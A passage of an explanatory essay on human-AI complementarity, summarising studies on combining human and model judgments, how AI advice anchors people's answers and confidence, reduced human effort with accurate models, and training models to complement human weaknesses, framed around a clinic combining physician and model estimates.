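The contrarian prompt made the model's own forecasts worse but slightly improved the results of combining them with human forecasts. On ForecastBench, the same prompt cut the correlation to 0.498, but the combined error was 0.153, compared with 0.154 for the recalibrated human forecasts alone. Asking a model to disagree therefore doesn't reliably produce useful disagreement.

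### People and models on the same questions

In October 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues published a much larger comparison of verdicts, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which extended Xu and colleagues' work to 3,957 questions from eight data sets. Some were about whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or whether an AI's message was deceptive. Others were about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, or tested knowledge of different cultures. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on an online panel. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict.

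The human verdicts were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The published figures imply this breakdown.

| Who was right | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 49.8% |
| Only the people | 12.7% |
| Only the model | 15.5% |
| Neither | 22.0% |

The oracle ceiling is therefore 78.0%, almost 13 points above the model alone. If the errors had been independent, people and the model would both have been wrong on only 13% of the questions, and the ceiling would have been 87%. They shared many mistakes, but there was still considerable room to improve on the model alone.

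A second model would have been less useful than the people. On the held-out test questions, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Pairing people with one of the models gave a ceiling of 78% or 79%, compared with 75% for the two models together. People corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight data sets, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

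Shi and colleagues chose hard tasks, keeping only those that a screening model got right less than 70% of the time. So the 12.7% doesn't measure how often people could correct a model in everyday use. When a model is right 95% of the time, people can correct it in at most 5% of cases, even if the two never err on the same case. Stronger models than Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were also available by the time the study appeared.

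Some of the disagreement seems to reflect different levels of caution. On robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, there were 66 cases where either the people or the model was right and the other was wrong. The people had refused the task in 63 of these cases, rightly in 48 and wrongly in 15. A stricter version of the model might have refused many of the same tasks without human help. Likewise, if a physician catches patients the model misses only because the physician worries about more patients, lowering the model's alarm threshold may work just as well.

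### Why the difference was hard to use

Shi and colleagues tried to get closer to the oracle ceiling with 260 routing configurations, each combining a data set, a measure of confidence, a way of recalibrating it and a pairing of people with a model. For each configuration, they used the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which should inflate accuracy. Average accuracy was still 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

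That average gives small data sets as much influence as large ones. When all the test questions were pooled, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 67.9% by using the consistency of answers to choose between Sonnet and unassisted people. The improvement was statistically reliable, but a perfect method of choosing between them would have reached 79.1%.

Confidence was a weak guide to who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, while the AUROC for agreement among the three people was only 0.64. On unsafe robot tasks, the model often gave the same wrong answer five times out of five. The people were sometimes unanimous too, and the rule settled ties in the model's favor, which discarded 39 correct human verdicts.

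The content of the model's answer was sometimes more informative. The questions about culture asked whether each of several statements was true, and usually exactly one was. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20. A router could use this pattern, but a developer could also just tell the model that most questions have one true answer. Before giving cases to a physician, a clinic should check whether it can correct the model's mistakes directly.

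### What happens when people see the model's answers

The human verdicts so far came from people who worked alone. Shi and colleagues also collected verdicts from people helped by a model. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale, without showing its confidence. In another, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

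| | People alone | With Sonnet's candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people became much less likely to be right on questions the model got wrong. They made up most of the loss on questions the model got right, which doesn't help a team that already has the model's answer. These figures imply that the oracle ceiling fell from 78% to about 72%. Gemini's help raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

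Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. On some of the questions about deception, Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right. In these cases, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one.

In one example, a trading program told its manager about an insider tip that had influenced its decision, and the question was whether the message was deceptive. All three people working alone correctly said it wasn't, while all three who saw Sonnet's candidate answers said it was, though less confidently.

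This is only indirect evidence about bare probabilities, because rationales can persuade people in ways that a figure like 70% can't. The assisted and unassisted answers also came from separate studies, and the researchers didn't establish random assignment, so the two groups may have differed. And the models had no web search when helping people, but could search when answering some of the factual questions alone. Bad help on those questions probably explains some of the decline.

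### Who goes first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and judged whether each of 33 findings was present. An AI gave its confidence in each finding, without explanation, and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis first, then saw the output and could revise.

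| | AI shown from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a finding present when the AI flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree. The correct answers came from a vote of 10 to 13 other radiologists, so they are more trustworthy for these findings. Seeing the AI's output first moved radiologists' answers closer to it, whether it was right or wrong. The differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists, but they resemble what Shi and colleagues found.

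Recording a diagnosis first kept the radiologists' judgments more independent, but they made almost no use of the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 judgments, including only about 5% of those that disagreed with its flags. Across all findings, the AI alone was 94% accurate and these radiologists were 90% accurate after seeing its output, so they ignored a lot of good advice.

This makes diagnosing first a poor way to get people to use advice but a good way to collect two separate opinions. If a clinic plans to combine the physician's 60% and the model's 70% by formula, it can record the 60% first and let the software do the rest, without asking the physician to revise anything. Diagnosing first also needn't take longer, since both groups averaged roughly three minutes per image.

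The red triangle used as a flag also seems to have influenced radiologists. Those who saw the AI's output from the start marked 20% of findings as present when its confidence was just below the flag's 60% threshold, and 48% when it was just above. For those who diagnosed first, the figures were 25% and 40%. Findings just above and below the threshold may differ somewhat, but the larger jump in the first group suggests that the flag can influence radiologists more than a few points of confidence do. A clinic that wants physicians to respond to the probability may do better to leave out the flag.

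### Confidence that drifts toward the model's

If the physician records an estimate before seeing the model's number for that patient, that number can't influence the estimate, but the physician has already seen the model's numbers for earlier patients. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such exposure changes people's confidence in their own answers.

In the study, 270 people predicted from personal details, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI, and another 40 alone. Even in the middle stage, they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated.

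During the middle stage, participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to 80.4%, and the gap shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations. After the AI was gone, the gap was still 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start. The results did not differ significantly whether the AI advised participants, shared the decision equally or decided while they watched.

Participants' accuracy didn't change, averaging about 64% when they answered without the AI's help. Someone who is right 64% of the time and moves from 70% to 78% confidence becomes less calibrated. Most participants were in this position, since 201 of the 270 were overconfident in the middle stage but still less confident than the AI. Before they saw the AI, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). Afterwards the correlation was 0.06 and then 0.03, neither distinguishable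 from zero.

No group answered all 120 questions without the AI, so people may have grown more confident partly because they got used to the task. But Li and colleagues found that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which familiarity wouldn't easily explain. The drift was also smaller when participants learned after each question whether they had been right.

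If physicians drift in the same way, their estimates will change meaning. A clinic may have found that when a physician gives patients a 60% chance of being ill, 60% of them are. After a year with a very confident model, the physician might give similar patients 70%. The clinic would then overstate the evidence behind the physician's estimates unless it recalculated the calibration and weights from recent cases. Telling physicians whether their patients turned out to be ill would probably help, as it did in the experiment.

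### Less effort when the model is good

People may also stop looking as carefully. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) discusses an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants from their applications. Some recruiters had an AI that was right 85% of the time, some had one that was right 75% of the time, and the rest had none. The researcher Ethan Mollick, whose summary Collins quotes, says that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and followed its recommendations blindly, which Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel". They also didn't improve with practice, while those with the weaker AI did.

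Collins reads the results as showing that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. This doesn't fit well with recruiters blindly following the AI, because always following the better one would have made them right about 85% of the time. They may have put in less effort and still overruled the AI too often. Collins concludes that it would be better to remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

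Collins also doubts that the difference in decision quality would replicate, since the result was barely statistically significant and the recruiters received only slightly different descriptions of the two AIs. He finds the reduction in time and effort more believable. Reduced effort would matter to a clinic that wants an independent gut estimate, because a physician who takes only a quick look at the patient has less chance to notice anything the model missed. A study of recruiters judging 44 applications can't show whether people lose skill after years of working with a model, but a clinic could check by having its physicians assess some patients without the model each month.

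### Training models to be strong where people are weak

If ordinary models make too many of the same mistakes as people, developers could train a model to be accurate on the cases people find difficult, even if it does worse on the others. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that this can backfire when a person decides whether to follow the model. People who feel confident about a case and see the model disagree may stop trusting it, and then ignore it on the cases where they need it.

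In the theory, people keep their own answer when they are confident. When they are unsure, they follow the model with a probability equal to how often it agrees with their confident answers.

Suppose a physician is confident about 50 patients and diagnoses 45 of them correctly, but is unsure about another 50 and would diagnose 25 of them correctly.

| | Ordinary model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
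| Accuracy on patients the physician is unsure about | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement on patients the physician is confident about | 90% | 60% |
| How often the unsure physician follows the model | 90% | 60% |
| Team's correct diagnoses out of 100 | 83.5 | 82 |

The specialised model is better exactly where the physician needs help, but the physician follows it less often and the team does slightly worse.

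The researchers propose using two models. One learns to agree with people on cases where people tend to be confident, and the other learns to be right on cases where people tend to be unsure. The person sees the answer of whichever model is more confident. The researchers tested this on photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

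| Kind of AI | AI alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model trained for people's weak cases | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The model trained for people's weak cases was almost nine points less accurate than the ordinary model, but its team did about a point better than the ordinary model's team. This supports choosing a model for the mistakes it corrects. But the researchers simulated every team decision, using human answers and confidence from a pilot study and their own rule for when people follow advice. They also stopped training each model at about human accuracy, to leave people something to contribute.

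People working with the two-model system formed the most accurate team, but they were right only 75.1% of the time, while the system alone was right 82.6% of the time. On these photographs, it would be better to leave the person out. Although the researchers designed the system around human weaknesses, the result was augmentation without complementarity, meaning that the team beat people working alone but not the system alone.

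A model trained to agree with people may also learn to repeat a confident physician's answers, in which case its agreement is no evidence that the physician is right.

A clinic that combines the numbers by formula doesn't need such a model, because frequent disagreement with the physician doesn't by itself reduce the weight a formula gives a model. The clinic needs only a model that does well where the physician does badly, and enough past cases to learn when to give that model more weight.
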